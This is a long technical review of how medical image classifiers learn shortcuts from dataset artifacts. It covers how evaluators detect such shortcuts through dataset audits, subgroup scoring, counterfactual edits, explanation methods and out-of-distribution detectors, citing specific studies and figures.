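A score near 0 is as alarming as a score near 1. It means the detector separates the two classes almost perfectly but ranks them in the opposite order, which happens when the altered images are the negatives.

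The detectors scored between 0.47 and 0.56 on the clean set and perfectly on the altered ones. On COVIDx, a popular public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, they scored 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. The researchers then trained one model on COVIDx and another on the clean set, which came from Henry Ford Health in Detroit. The COVIDx model scored 1.00 on its own test images and between 0.57 and 0.61 on three outside datasets. The Henry Ford model scored 0.78 on its own test images and between 0.75 and 0.79 on outside datasets. Choosing between the models by their scores on their own test images would have favored the one that did worse on outside data.

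The stated rule is to flag a dataset when the score differs significantly from 0.5, but with thousands of images even a trivial difference is statistically significant. One of the three outside datasets scored 0.45 for sharpness, with a confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.46, yet Zhang and colleagues counted it as clean. They were probably right, since a detective of the same design had scored 0.56 on the clean set, which is farther from 0.5. The smallest departure they flagged was a score of 0.37, which is 0.13 from 0.5. Their working threshold was therefore somewhere between 0.06 and 0.13 from 0.5, and nobody had set it beforehand.

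Even when a threshold is fixed in advance, researchers can still choose which result to compare with it. In a third mammography collection, CBIS-DDSM, image dimensions predicted cancer at an average of 0.65 over 20 random splits of the data, above Toufah and colleagues' limit. On the official splits, the collection's two halves scored 0.56 and 0.59, below the limit. The researchers state openly that they chose to use the average after seeing the results.

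### Whether a model could see the artifact

An artifact that predicts the label can still be harmless if the model has no way to detect it. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration that gives every recorded attribute of a dataset, such as the patient's sex or the year of the photograph, two separate scores. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability is how well a network can recover the attribute from the image.

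Utility is the mutual information between attribute $A$ and label $Y$,

$$MI(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. In the ink example, half the moles are malignant, so the uncertainty about a mole is 1 bit. Once someone knows whether there is ink, the odds are nine to one and the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits. Ink therefore has a utility of 0.53 bits. In the balanced set it has none. (G-AUDIT also rescales the result and corrects it for chance.)

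To measure detectability, researchers train a network to predict the attribute from the image, then compute the mutual information between its predictions and the truth. This method can make an artifact seem detectable when it is only correlated with the diagnosis. In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) left a set of skin photographs untouched but labeled some as having an artifact, and gave that label to malignant moles more often than to benign ones. Networks predicted the label well above chance because they could recognize malignant moles and guess from there. The apparent signal vanished when the researchers measured detectability separately among malignant and benign images, where the diagnosis can't help.

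Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 skin photographs. The year of collection and the original height and width of the image posed the greatest risk, with utilities of about 0.05 and detectabilities between 0.86 and 0.89, even though the researchers had resized every photograph first. Age had a utility of 0.035 but a detectability of only 0.11. Skin color was easier to detect, at 0.42, but had no utility.

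An image's size can identify the camera or clinic it came from. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) describes a dataset from a cancer clinic and a general skin clinic. The clinics used different cameras, and the cancer clinic often laid a ruler beside the lesion to track its growth. A model trained on these photographs can learn to associate the camera and the ruler with cancer.

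An attribute with a utility of only 0.05, on a scale where 1 means that it fully reveals the label, can still substantially reduce performance. To estimate the loss, Drenkow and colleagues stamped a conspicuous watermark on images, varied how strongly it was associated with malignancy, and trained a model at each strength. They then tested each model on images where the association was reversed, as in the reversed row of the ink table. At the utilities they had found for year and size, AUROC was about 0.2 lower. This is a worst case, since real camera traces are fainter than a watermark and a clinic is unlikely to reverse the pattern completely.

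The 2023 results give some reason to trust the scores. The method detected the inserted artifact in 32 of 36 combinations of artifact and strength of association. The other four involved light JPEG compression, which hardly affected the trained models. Among artifacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to cause larger drops.

The tool can only score attributes that someone has recorded. The ISIC audit had no column for ink or rulers, so it couldn't have flagged either. Pavlak and colleagues had labels for both in a smaller skin dataset, and ranked both below the source of the photograph as a concern. Someone also has to judge whether a high score indicates an artifact, because a genuine symptom also has high utility and detectability.

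### Scoring the trained model within subgroups

Data can contain a shortcut that a particular model doesn't use. One way to check whether the model uses it is to score the model only on images where the shortcut can't help, such as a set in which every photograph has ink.

Plain accuracy is the wrong score for this. The ink set as collected has 500 inked photographs, 450 of them malignant. The ink-reading model calls all 500 malignant and is right 90% of the time, the same as before. Balanced accuracy and AUROC reveal the problem, since both fall to 50% when the model gives every photograph in this group the same answer.

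The evaluator can instead balance the whole set by discarding photographs until all four combinations are equally common. A strong shortcut has few counterexamples, and here the smallest groups have only 50 photographs each. Balancing therefore leaves 200 of the original 1,000 photographs, which gives a 50% score a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way.

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* reports a real example of the fall to 50%. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) tested a model that found hip fractures in X-rays. According to a summary by Toufah and colleagues, its predictions dropped to chance on a test set in which fractures were equally common across patient characteristics and hospital procedures. The scanner model could be identified from the image with an AUROC of 1.00.

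A shortcut can also be a real biological feature. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026) describes a study, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, of models that predict a tumor's molecular traits from its appearance under the microscope. The researchers analyzed more than 8,000 patient samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer. A model meant to detect mutations in the gene BRAF, for example, may instead learn to recognize microsatellite instability, a defect in DNA repair that often accompanies them. The model is then reliable only when the two occur together.

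Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers scored models within a single group, such as only high-grade breast cancers or only tumors with microsatellite instability. They also compared the models with a simple clinical baseline, tumor grade, which pathologists already assess. On some tasks deep learning scored just over 80%, while grade alone scored about 75%. The university calls these "accuracy scores" without defining the measure. An AUROC of 75% would mean that grade is informative about the trait, but plain accuracy of 75% might not, because answering "no" every time is 75% accurate if 75% of patients lack the trait.

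A model may perform worse within a subgroup even if it uses the right signal. High-grade tumors, for example, resemble one another more than tumors in general do, so they may be harder to tell apart. An evaluator can check by training a second model on balanced data. If the second model does clearly better within the subgroup, the images contained a signal that the original model could have used but didn't.

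Splitting the images into subgroups by one artifact also controls for only that artifact. Among photographs that all have ink, a ruler may still predict cancer. The images can be split by both ink and ruler, but each further split leaves fewer images in the smallest group.

### Testing at other hospitals and on other machines

Testing a system at another hospital doesn't require a list of suspected artifacts, because all the local practices change at once. For the same reason, the results are hard to interpret. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks, each to detect both collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs. They trained the networks on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a Boston hospital.

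| Network and condition | AUROC on CheXpert | AUROC on MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, collapsed lung | 0.914 | 0.836 |
| DenseNet-121, collapsed lung | 0.935 | 0.810 |
| ResNet-50, fluid | 0.932 | 0.855 |
| DenseNet-121, fluid | 0.926 | 0.853 |

DenseNet detected collapsed lungs better than ResNet on the internal test but worse on the external test. This reversal is suggestive at most, because the internal test had only 202 images. Its confidence interval for ResNet on collapsed lungs ran from 0.81 to 0.99, which includes ResNet's external score. The researchers had also used those 202 images to choose the best version of each network, which tends to inflate the internal scores and therefore the apparent drop. The evidence of a drop for fluid is stronger, because the internal and external confidence intervals don't overlap.

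Even a reliably measured drop in performance at a new hospital can have several causes. The patients, equipment or labeling habits may differ, and any of these differences can lower a model's performance even if it hasn't learned a shortcut. To isolate one cause, an evaluator has to vary it and hold the others constant.

Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, did this for equipment. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the sound waves that come back. They had calf images of 295 people, some healthy and some with narrowed leg arteries, from two machines of the same model. By choosing which people to include, they could set the correlation between machine and disease to any value they liked. They measured it with the phi coefficient,

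$$\varphi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ count the diseased people imaged on the first and second machine, and $c$ and $d$ count the healthy ones. With ink in place of the machine, φ would be 0.8 for the mole photographs as collected, 0 for the balanced set and −0.8 for the reversed one.

They trained one set of networks at a φ of −0.5 and another at 0, then tested both at values from −1 to 1. The networks trained on correlated data did well when the test data had the same correlation or a stronger one, but got steadily worse as the correlation weakened and reversed. These networks tended to call people diseased on one machine and healthy on the other. The share of healthy people they correctly called healthy differed by 50 percentage points between machines, with a confidence interval of 19 to 75. The networks trained on balanced data performed about equally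 well across the range.

Bias was already visible at a φ of 0.25 in either direction. For the moles, that would mean ink on 62.5% of the malignant ones and 37.5% of the benign ones, a difference few people would notice while browsing the images. The networks learned the shortcut partly because the real task was hard. They identified the machine perfectly but scored only about 0.77 on the disease. A weak correlation might do less harm where the disease is easier to see. The two machines were also slightly different versions of the same model, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

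Plotting the score against φ is more informative than testing the model at one other hospital. That test gives a single point on the curve, often at an unknown φ. If the second hospital also uses its newer machine for sicker patients, the model will look sound there even if it has learned to recognize the machine instead of the disease.

### Shortcuts that nobody listed

Planned tests can miss an artifact, as they did in CMMD. Toufah and colleagues set aside one part of the collection because it was almost entirely malignant, and kept the part with similar numbers of benign and malignant cases. That part passed both of their planned tests. Image dimensions had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because every image in the collection is the same size, and texture had an AUROC of 0.58. They then tested the serial number in each patient's identifier, which predicted cancer with an AUROC of 0.99. The collection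 lists patients in long runs with the same diagnosis, including a stretch of about three tenths of the list with no malignant cases.

A network given only pixels doesn't have the serial number, but the images could contain the same information. This would happen if the hospital added patients in batches and any setting changed between batches. Toufah and colleagues did not test for that, and we can't tell from any of the three scores whether the dataset is harmless or badly compromised.

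Looking through the images may not reveal the artifact. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) reports that general-purpose vision models pick up traces, largely invisible to people, of the camera model, focal length, sharpening and JPEG compression. The more closely these traces correlated with the content of the training images, the more sensitive the models became to them.

An evaluator can, however, test for many traces at once, without knowing what they are, by training a network to identify where an image came from. Bender and colleagues applied five corrections to remove the differences between their two machines, and a network still identified the machine with an AUROC of 0.98 from a square of tissue three millimeters wide. Some trace of the source will probably survive any cleaning, so it is more useful to collect diseased and healthy cases in the same proportions from every hospital, machine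 and period. The traces left in the images then no longer predict the diagnosis.

Balanced collection doesn't help with a shortcut that accompanies the disease everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, and networks have learned to recognize the drain instead of the collapse. The drain predicts the diagnosis at every hospital and on every machine, so the model would pass a test at a new site and then fail on untreated patients. To catch this, the evaluator has to know how hospitals treat a collapsed lung, and then score untreated patients separately.

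## How can an evaluator show that a trained model uses an artifact, and do heat maps help?

Scoring a model within subgroups can show that it does badly where a shortcut doesn't help, but the patients in those subgroups may also differ in other ways. A counterfactual pair gives more direct evidence because its two versions differ only in the artifact. But an evaluator can make such pairs only for artifacts that somebody already suspects. Developers increasingly use heat maps, which color the parts of an image that influenced the answer, to find unsuspected artifacts.

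### Counting the answers that change

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, reduce a set of such pairs to one number, the spurious score. It concerns one artifact and the class $j$ that the artifact accompanied in training. Among inputs that lack the artifact and that the model $f$ does not assign to $j$, the score is the share that moves to $j$ when the evaluator adds the artifact:

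$$SC_j = P\big(f(x + \text{artifact}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Suppose a model sees 260 photographs of moles without ink and calls 60 malignant and 200 benign. The evaluator adds ink to the 200, and the model now calls 170 of them malignant. The spurious score is 170/200, or 0.85. The other 60 are excluded because the model had already called them malignant.

Adebayo and colleagues call a model "spurious" if it scores above 0.85 for any artifact they planted, and "normal" if it scores below 0.1 for all of them. Those limits suit an experiment that needs clear-cut cases, but real products can score between them.

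Surgical ink on the skin affected a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. For *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), researchers photographed the same 130 skin lesions with and without violet ink. The classifier correctly labeled 90 of the 107 benign moles (84.1%) as benign without ink, but only 49 (45.8%) with it. It detected 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 with it.

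Those counts put the spurious score between 0.46 and 0.65. Without ink, the classifier called 91 moles benign (90 correctly, plus the melanoma it missed). With ink, it must have changed between 42 and 59 of those calls to "melanoma", depending on how many calls it changed the other way. By the definitions above, this classifier is neither spurious nor normal, though ink reversed about half of its benign calls or more.

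AUROC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, because ink generally raised the melanoma scores but mostly preserved their ranking. A clinic that uses a fixed threshold still gets the extra false alarms.

The researchers also cropped the ink out of the photographs, and the classifier then correctly classified 97.2% of the benign moles, more than in the photographs that never had ink. Cropping also removed surrounding skin and made the mole fill more of the frame, and one of those changes evidently helped. Someone who compared only the marked and cropped versions would have attributed 55 false alarms to the ink instead of 41.

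Dark corners, where the tube of the doctor's magnifier blocks the view, matter less. The commercial classifier Moleanalyzer-Pro correctly classified 96.5% of 173 benign lesions as benign in plain photographs, and did about as well when the corners had small or medium shadows. With large shadows, that fell to 87.9%, so a test with only small shadows would have missed the drop. The classifier's AUROC stayed at 0.96 throughout.

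Any edit might change a model's output a little, so a pair test needs a control. When DeGrave and colleagues tested their COVID-19 models, they swapped the letters that mark left and right between a positive and a negative X-ray. The style of letter more common among positives raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other style lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the output significantly less. The spurious score doesn't include such a control. If a neutral gray patch moves 60% of inputs to the same class, a score of 0.85 for ink is much weaker evidence that the model uses ink than it appears.

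### Editing disease into an X-ray

Adding an enlarged heart to an X-ray takes an image generator, whereas a letter can be pasted on. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes an editor that takes a real chest X-ray and a short text such as "right upper lobe mass" and redraws the image with that finding. The paper uses it to test whether models treat one disease as evidence for another, a shortcut that involves no artifact. A pneumonia detector that reacts to an enlarged heart, for example, has much the same fault as one that reacts to a pasted letter.

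The researchers first had a radiologist and a radiology resident check 400 edited images each. The two readers judged 745 of the 800 images realistic. Six of the eight findings appeared in 89% to 99% of the images that were supposed to have them. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, which appeared in only 76% and 70%. The readers saw no unedited X-rays, so we don't know how many real images they would have called unrealistic.

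Cooke and colleagues then took X-rays with normal reports, made six edited versions of each and ran four existing models on them. All four models changed their predictions for diseases that the edits had not added. ELIXR-B's predictions for pneumonia and edema (fluid in the lungs) rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+, the least affected model, still raised its predictions for every other finding by 20 to 58 points when the editor added a lung mass.

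Some of those changes may be correct, because the editor adds findings that its user didn't request. An enlarged heart appeared in 35% to 50% of the images edited for most other findings, and in 92% of those edited for edema, which often accompanies heart trouble. A model that reports an enlarged heart in such an image is correct. If adding edema raises the hernia score, that is better evidence of a shortcut, because the readers saw few unrequested findings other than enlarged hearts and edema.

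The models may also be reacting to the redrawing itself. Two of them tended to report edema whatever the editor had added, and Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may contain changes no human reader can see. One control would be to have the editor redraw each X-ray as a normal chest, then subtract any shift this causes in the models' outputs.

Training on a mixture of real and edited X-rays improved a model's AUROC by 3% to 19% on internal tests, and by 1% to 11% for five of six findings on external tests. But the training also made the model tend to underrate a second disease when one was already present, because each edited image had only one added disease.

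In *Trick-or-Treat*, Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the method to current general-purpose models and pairs of images. For each of 40 real chest X-rays, they generated two photographs of the same invented person, one with an outward sign of the disease shown on the X-ray, such as crusted chickenpox blisters, and one with an unrelated look-alike, such as pimples. Each model described every photograph twice, once alone and once next to the X-ray.

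GPT-6 Astra falsely reported a significant abnormality in 15 of the 40 look-alike photographs when it saw them alone, and in 23 when it also saw the X-ray. Claude Fable 5.1's false reports rose from 10 to 18. Gemini 4 Argon's rose from 14 to 18, which could be chance. In one case, GPT-6 Astra correctly identified pale-yellow nail polish in the photograph alone, but reported thickened, discolored nails when it also saw an X-ray that would fit yellow nail syndrome.

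The same habit helped on the 40 photographs that did match the X-ray. GPT-6 Astra made errors on six of them when given the photographs alone and on one when also given the X-ray. An evaluator who tested only matching pairs would have taken this improvement for skill at combining evidence.

### What an explanation method computes

All of these evaluators knew which artifact they were looking for. Explanation methods are supposed to help when the artifact is unknown, and Adebayo and colleagues tested three families of these methods.

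Feature attribution gives every pixel a relevance score and displays the scores as a heat map. The simplest version uses the gradient, which is how much the class score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. If the class score were $S = 2a + 0.1b$ for pixels with brightness $a$ and $b$, the gradients would be 2 and 0.1, and the first pixel would look twenty times as important. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation traces the answer back through the network and discards negative contributions along the way.

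Integrated gradients, another popular version, starts from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, usually all black, and adds up the gradients as that image gradually turns into the real one:

$$M(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})\big)}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

When the baseline is black, the first factor, $x - \bar{x}$, is zero wherever the real image is black, and so is the relevance. The map would therefore leave black corners blank even if the classifier depended heavily on them.

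For concept activation, the evaluator supplies examples of a concept, such as a few hundred images with hospital tags. A simple classifier learns which direction in the network's internal numbers separates those images from others, and the method then calculates how much a step in that direction changes the class score. The method gives one result for each concept the evaluator thought of.

Training-point ranking estimates how much the model's error on a given input would change if a particular training image had been given more weight in training, and lists the most influential images first. If the evaluator submits an X-ray with a hospital tag and the top of the list is full of tagged X-rays, the model may be using the tag.

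### Artifacts planted on purpose

Testing these methods requires models whose faults are already known. Adebayo and colleagues trained such models on X-rays of hands (sorted into five stages of growth), X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. In the hand data, for example, every pre-puberty X-ray got a tag reading "MGH". They then used the spurious score to confirm which models relied on the artifact.

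They compared explanations in three ways:

- The known-signal measure takes a spurious model and an image with the artifact, and compares the explanation with an ideal one that picks out the artifact and nothing else. High similarity is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure takes images without the artifact and compares the explanations from a spurious and a normal model. High similarity is bad, because someone who has only clean images would see nothing unusual.
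- The false-alarm measure takes images with the artifact and again compares the two models. High similarity is bad here too, since the normal model's explanation would then suggest a fault it doesn't have. A variant compares the normal model's explanation with the ideal artifact-only one.

They measured heat map similarity with SSIM, an index that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They counted 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. The table shows how closely each heat map matched the ideal "tag only" map, for models that used the tag and models that didn't.

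| Method | Hands, model uses tag | Hands, model doesn't | Dogs, model uses tag | Dogs, model doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag when the model uses it, but they also highlight it when the model doesn't. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient map matched the tag better for the model that didn't use it than for the one that did. So a bright patch over a tag is weak evidence that the model uses the tag. With the blurred background, none of the heat maps reliably indicated the fault, even though the researchers knew where to look.

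The result for unknown artifacts is less clear than the paper claims. On clean images, the heat maps of spurious and normal models had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods, which is weak or just above weak on the paper's own scale. A difference that large should expose the fault, unless two normal models differ just as much from each other, and the number is hard to interpret without that comparison. A practitioner who has no normal model to compare against couldn't see the difference in any case.

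Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it missed the blur. It raised few false alarms. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results for spurious and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. Training-point ranking responded to all three artifacts, but only if the evaluator submitted an image containing the artifact.

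A common quality check on those rankings counts how many of the top training images belong to the same class as the input. This is misleading here because only one class had the artifact, so a ranking full of images with the artifact passes easily and the faulty model looks sound.

### Two hundred people with explanations in hand

Similarity scores can't tell us what a person would make of an explanation, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants looked at a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without one type of explanation, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend it for use. The researchers warned one group about possible artifacts and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings:

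| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People rejected the faulty model only when they had concept activation plus a warning. Everyone else who had an explanation rated it 3, the middle of the scale, and people who saw only predictions would have recommended it.

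I would not call the heat maps useless on this evidence, though.

Participants who had no warning rated the normal model 4 and the spurious model 3 when they had heat maps or concept scores, a one-point difference in the right direction. Training-point ranking lowered the ratings of both models, so it made participants more doubtful in general.

### The reply

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to the measures. They tested the measures on fake explanation methods, including one that produced heat maps of pure noise. The noise maps scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, and perfect maps scored 1.000. A measure that hardly separates noise from perfect maps can't support fine distinctions, so the narrow gaps in the dog columns above deserve little weight. This objection doesn't affect the study with participants, which doesn't depend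 on SSIM.

Their alternative replaces the human reader with a program:

1. Choose an artifact, and train 100 models that rely on it and 100 that don't.
2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model produced it.
3. Test that classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 models. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 0.5 means that the explanations contain nothing it could use.

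On simple drawn shapes with a small square added in one corner, heat maps scored 0.80, training-point ranking 0.89 and a concept method 0.72. With random noise over the whole image, which is hard to see in a heat map, the scores were 0.72, 0.80 and 0.74. Explanations of images without the square were also informative. When these images came from the class that had the square in training, heat maps scored 0.84 and training-point ranking 0.94, but heat maps scored 0.59 when the images came from other classes.

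So the information is often there even when people can't see it. It is harder to extract, because the classifier learned from 70 models with a known artifact and 70 without, and an evaluator who could assemble those would already know what to look for. A better test would train the classifier on models that rely on squares and stripes, then try it on models that rely on noise. The drawn shapes are also far simpler than an X-ray.

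### Where explanations have helped

Heat maps helped DeGrave and colleagues. The maps often highlighted side markers, the edges of the image, the outline of the heart, and arrows that appeared only in the X-rays taken from journals and websites. Radiologists don't routinely look for COVID-19 in any of those places. The artifacts were visible and present in the images being examined, and Adebayo and colleagues also found that heat maps can work under those conditions.

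Besides making heat maps, the researchers trained a generative network to turn COVID-19-negative X-rays into images resembling positive ones, and vice versa, without telling it which features to change. The network altered the lungs in medically sensible ways, but it also added and removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The COVID-19 models then assigned the altered images to their new class.

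This method finds possible artifacts automatically and can pick up differences that a heat map misses. Because it changes everything at once, it can't show which change affected the prediction. Showing that required the marker swaps described earlier and another edit, in which moving the collarbones to the top of the image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

Another automatic method, ACE, cuts images into segments and groups similar ones, so it can find concepts that nobody has named. Adebayo and colleagues expect it to find a tag but not a blur, because a blur isn't a segment.

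In the surgical-ink study, heat maps also highlighted the blue markings, but the paired photographs had already established the markings' effect. The maps therefore only supported what was already known.

Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* describes a more recent success, from materials science. In a study published in *Communications Materials* in October 2026, Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University trained two networks to estimate the amounts of two crystal forms in a titanium alloy from the pattern that X-rays make when they scatter off it. Both networks had first been trained on everyday photographs, and one had also been trained on simulated patterns. Both were then trained on just 250 real patterns.

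The two networks, one trained with simulations and one without, were similarly accurate. Robustness tests and attention maps showed that the network trained without simulations relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the other used the Bragg reflections, the peaks that the crystal structure produces. Maps are easier to read here than in most of medicine because physics determines where the signal should be. The researchers could also compare the faulty model with a sound one, and their robustness tests didn't depend on the maps.

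A heat map that highlights meaningful features is weaker evidence than one that highlights an artifact. *Knowledge-Driven XRD Phase Identification via Multi-View Retrieval and Explanation* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a model that identifies materials from X-ray diffraction patterns. The regions marked as important match meaningful features of the crystals, and the paper takes this as a sign that the model isn't relying on artifacts of the dataset. But *SPEAR* (2026), a paper on making such explanations more reliable, warns that explanations of accurate models often point to the wrong part of the data.

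Even a correct heat map shows only which parts of the input the model used. A peak's position reflects the spacing of the atoms, while its width reflects both disorder in the material and the instrument. A model that recognizes the instrument from the width would produce a map with the same bright peaks as a model that relies on the material's own properties. To distinguish the two, an evaluator could broaden the peaks slightly, as another instrument would, without moving them, and check whether the model names a different material.

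## How do detectors decide that an input is foreign, and can they?

Even an evaluator who has found a model's shortcuts can't list every input the model will receive, so developers attach an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. Most detectors score an input using the classifier's confidence or its features (the numbers its second-to-last layer computes from the image). Others model the training images directly or learn from examples of foreign inputs.

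Li and colleagues argue that nearly all of these methods measure the wrong thing. Low confidence means no label scores clearly higher than the others, and distant features mean the input had an unusual effect on the network, but neither is the same as the input coming from a different source. Most of their objections hold, though a few support weaker conclusions than the ones they draw.

### Confidence

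The simplest detector uses the classifier's highest probability as its score:

$$s(x) = \max_i p_i$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the maximum softmax probability, a classifier's confidence in its top answer, to catch both wrong answers and foreign inputs. The absolute value of this score means little. When they gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Yet the AUROC for separating noise from digits was 0.90, because real digits usually got even higher confidence. Detection depends only on how the inputs rank, so an overconfident classifier can still detect foreign inputs fairly well. The ranking gets worse as foreign inputs become more similar to the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on the Wall Street Journal, AUROC was 0.80 on tweets but 0.61 on blog posts.

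The overall level of the raw scores, which softmax discards, may be informative. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps it. The energy of an input with raw scores $s_i$ is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{s_i}$$

and the detector rejects inputs with high energy. Take one input with raw scores of 6 and 3, and another with 3 and 0. The gap is 3 in both cases, so both get a confidence of 95.3%. But the log-sum-exp, which is the energy with its sign reversed, is 6.05 for the first input and 3.05 for the second. A threshold of 5 would accept one and reject the other.

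On a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, scoring inputs by energy instead of confidence lowered the average FPR95 over six foreign datasets from 51% to 33%. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six datasets. Much of the gain is therefore specific to the threshold that FPR95 uses.

The usual training loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so it doesn't determine the level of the energy. Adding 5 to every score lowers the energy by 5 and leaves the loss unchanged. This weakens Liu and colleagues' argument that training lowers the energy of the training inputs, so that high energy marks unfamiliar ones. How informative the energy level is can vary from network to network.

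It varies a lot. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) tested energy and several refinements of it on networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives the average FPR95 for energy and two of the refinements, ASH-S and the paper's own method, RAS.

| Network | Energy | ASH-S | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50% | 35% | 41% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 72% | 81% | 47% |
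| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 99.7% | 45% |
| ViT-B/16 | 88% | 98.7% | 55% |

ASH-S keeps only the largest features and multiplies them by $e^r$, where $r$ is the sum of all the features divided by the sum of the kept ones. ResNet-50 has no negative features, so $r$ is always at least 1. The other three networks can have negative features, which can make the total tiny or negative and the multiplier meaningless. ASH-S did worse than guessing on ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16. RAS replaces each input's largest feature with the average largest value among valid images, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on. Its performance varies less across networks, but it still accepts about half of the foreign images. Someone who chose a detector by its results on ResNet-50 would have picked ASH-S, which accepts almost every foreign image on ConvNeXt-B.

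Rounding can also make plain confidence look worse than it is. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) noticed in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds many high probabilities to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. On one very confident CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.86 with 32-bit numbers and 0.95 with 64-bit numbers. This rounding may explain part of some published improvements over the softmax baseline.

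Li and colleagues object that uncertainty about the label is different from foreignness, and more precise arithmetic doesn't solve this problem. Many valid ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and confidence is low. When the researchers compared only these photographs with foreign ones, AUROC was about 0.6. A network can also be confident about a foreign input. The researchers trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and showed it dogs. It labeled many of the dogs as trucks, with the same confidence it had for real trucks.

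They then measured how common such errors are in 14 networks, using ImageNet as the valid data and three other collections as the foreign data. Maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%. Energy and two other confidence scores also averaged over 60%.

Softmax may measure the wrong kind of uncertainty. Several networks trained separately on the same data may each be confident about a foreign image but disagree on its label, and this disagreement could reveal that the image is foreign. Li and colleagues respond that the disagreement comes from a shortage of training data, and that with enough valid examples the networks would agree even though just as many foreign inputs would exist. In a small experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection did get worse as the training set grew. Disagreement therefore can't define foreignness, but it could still be a useful tool for hospitals,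 whose training sets are often small.

### Distance from the training features

A second family ignores the answer and checks whether the features lie near those of the training images. Mahalanobis distance, which *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced for this purpose, measures how far the feature vector $h$ is from the average $\mu_c$ of the nearest class $c$:

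$$s(x) = -\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the features vary within a class, so the formula measures deviations relative to normal variation. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 2 and another has 0.5. An input 2 units from the class average has a squared distance of $(2/2)^2 = 1$ if the deviation is on the first feature and $(2/0.5)^2 = 16$ if it is on the second.

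The formula assumes that each class's features form a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape, but real features often don't fit this assumption. According to *MahaVar* (2026), a recent refinement, Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++ makes the features fit better by first scaling every feature vector to the same length.

The nearest-neighbor method assumes no shape at all. It uses the distance to the $k$-th closest training image:

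$$s(x) = -\lVert h - h_{(k)} \rVert$$

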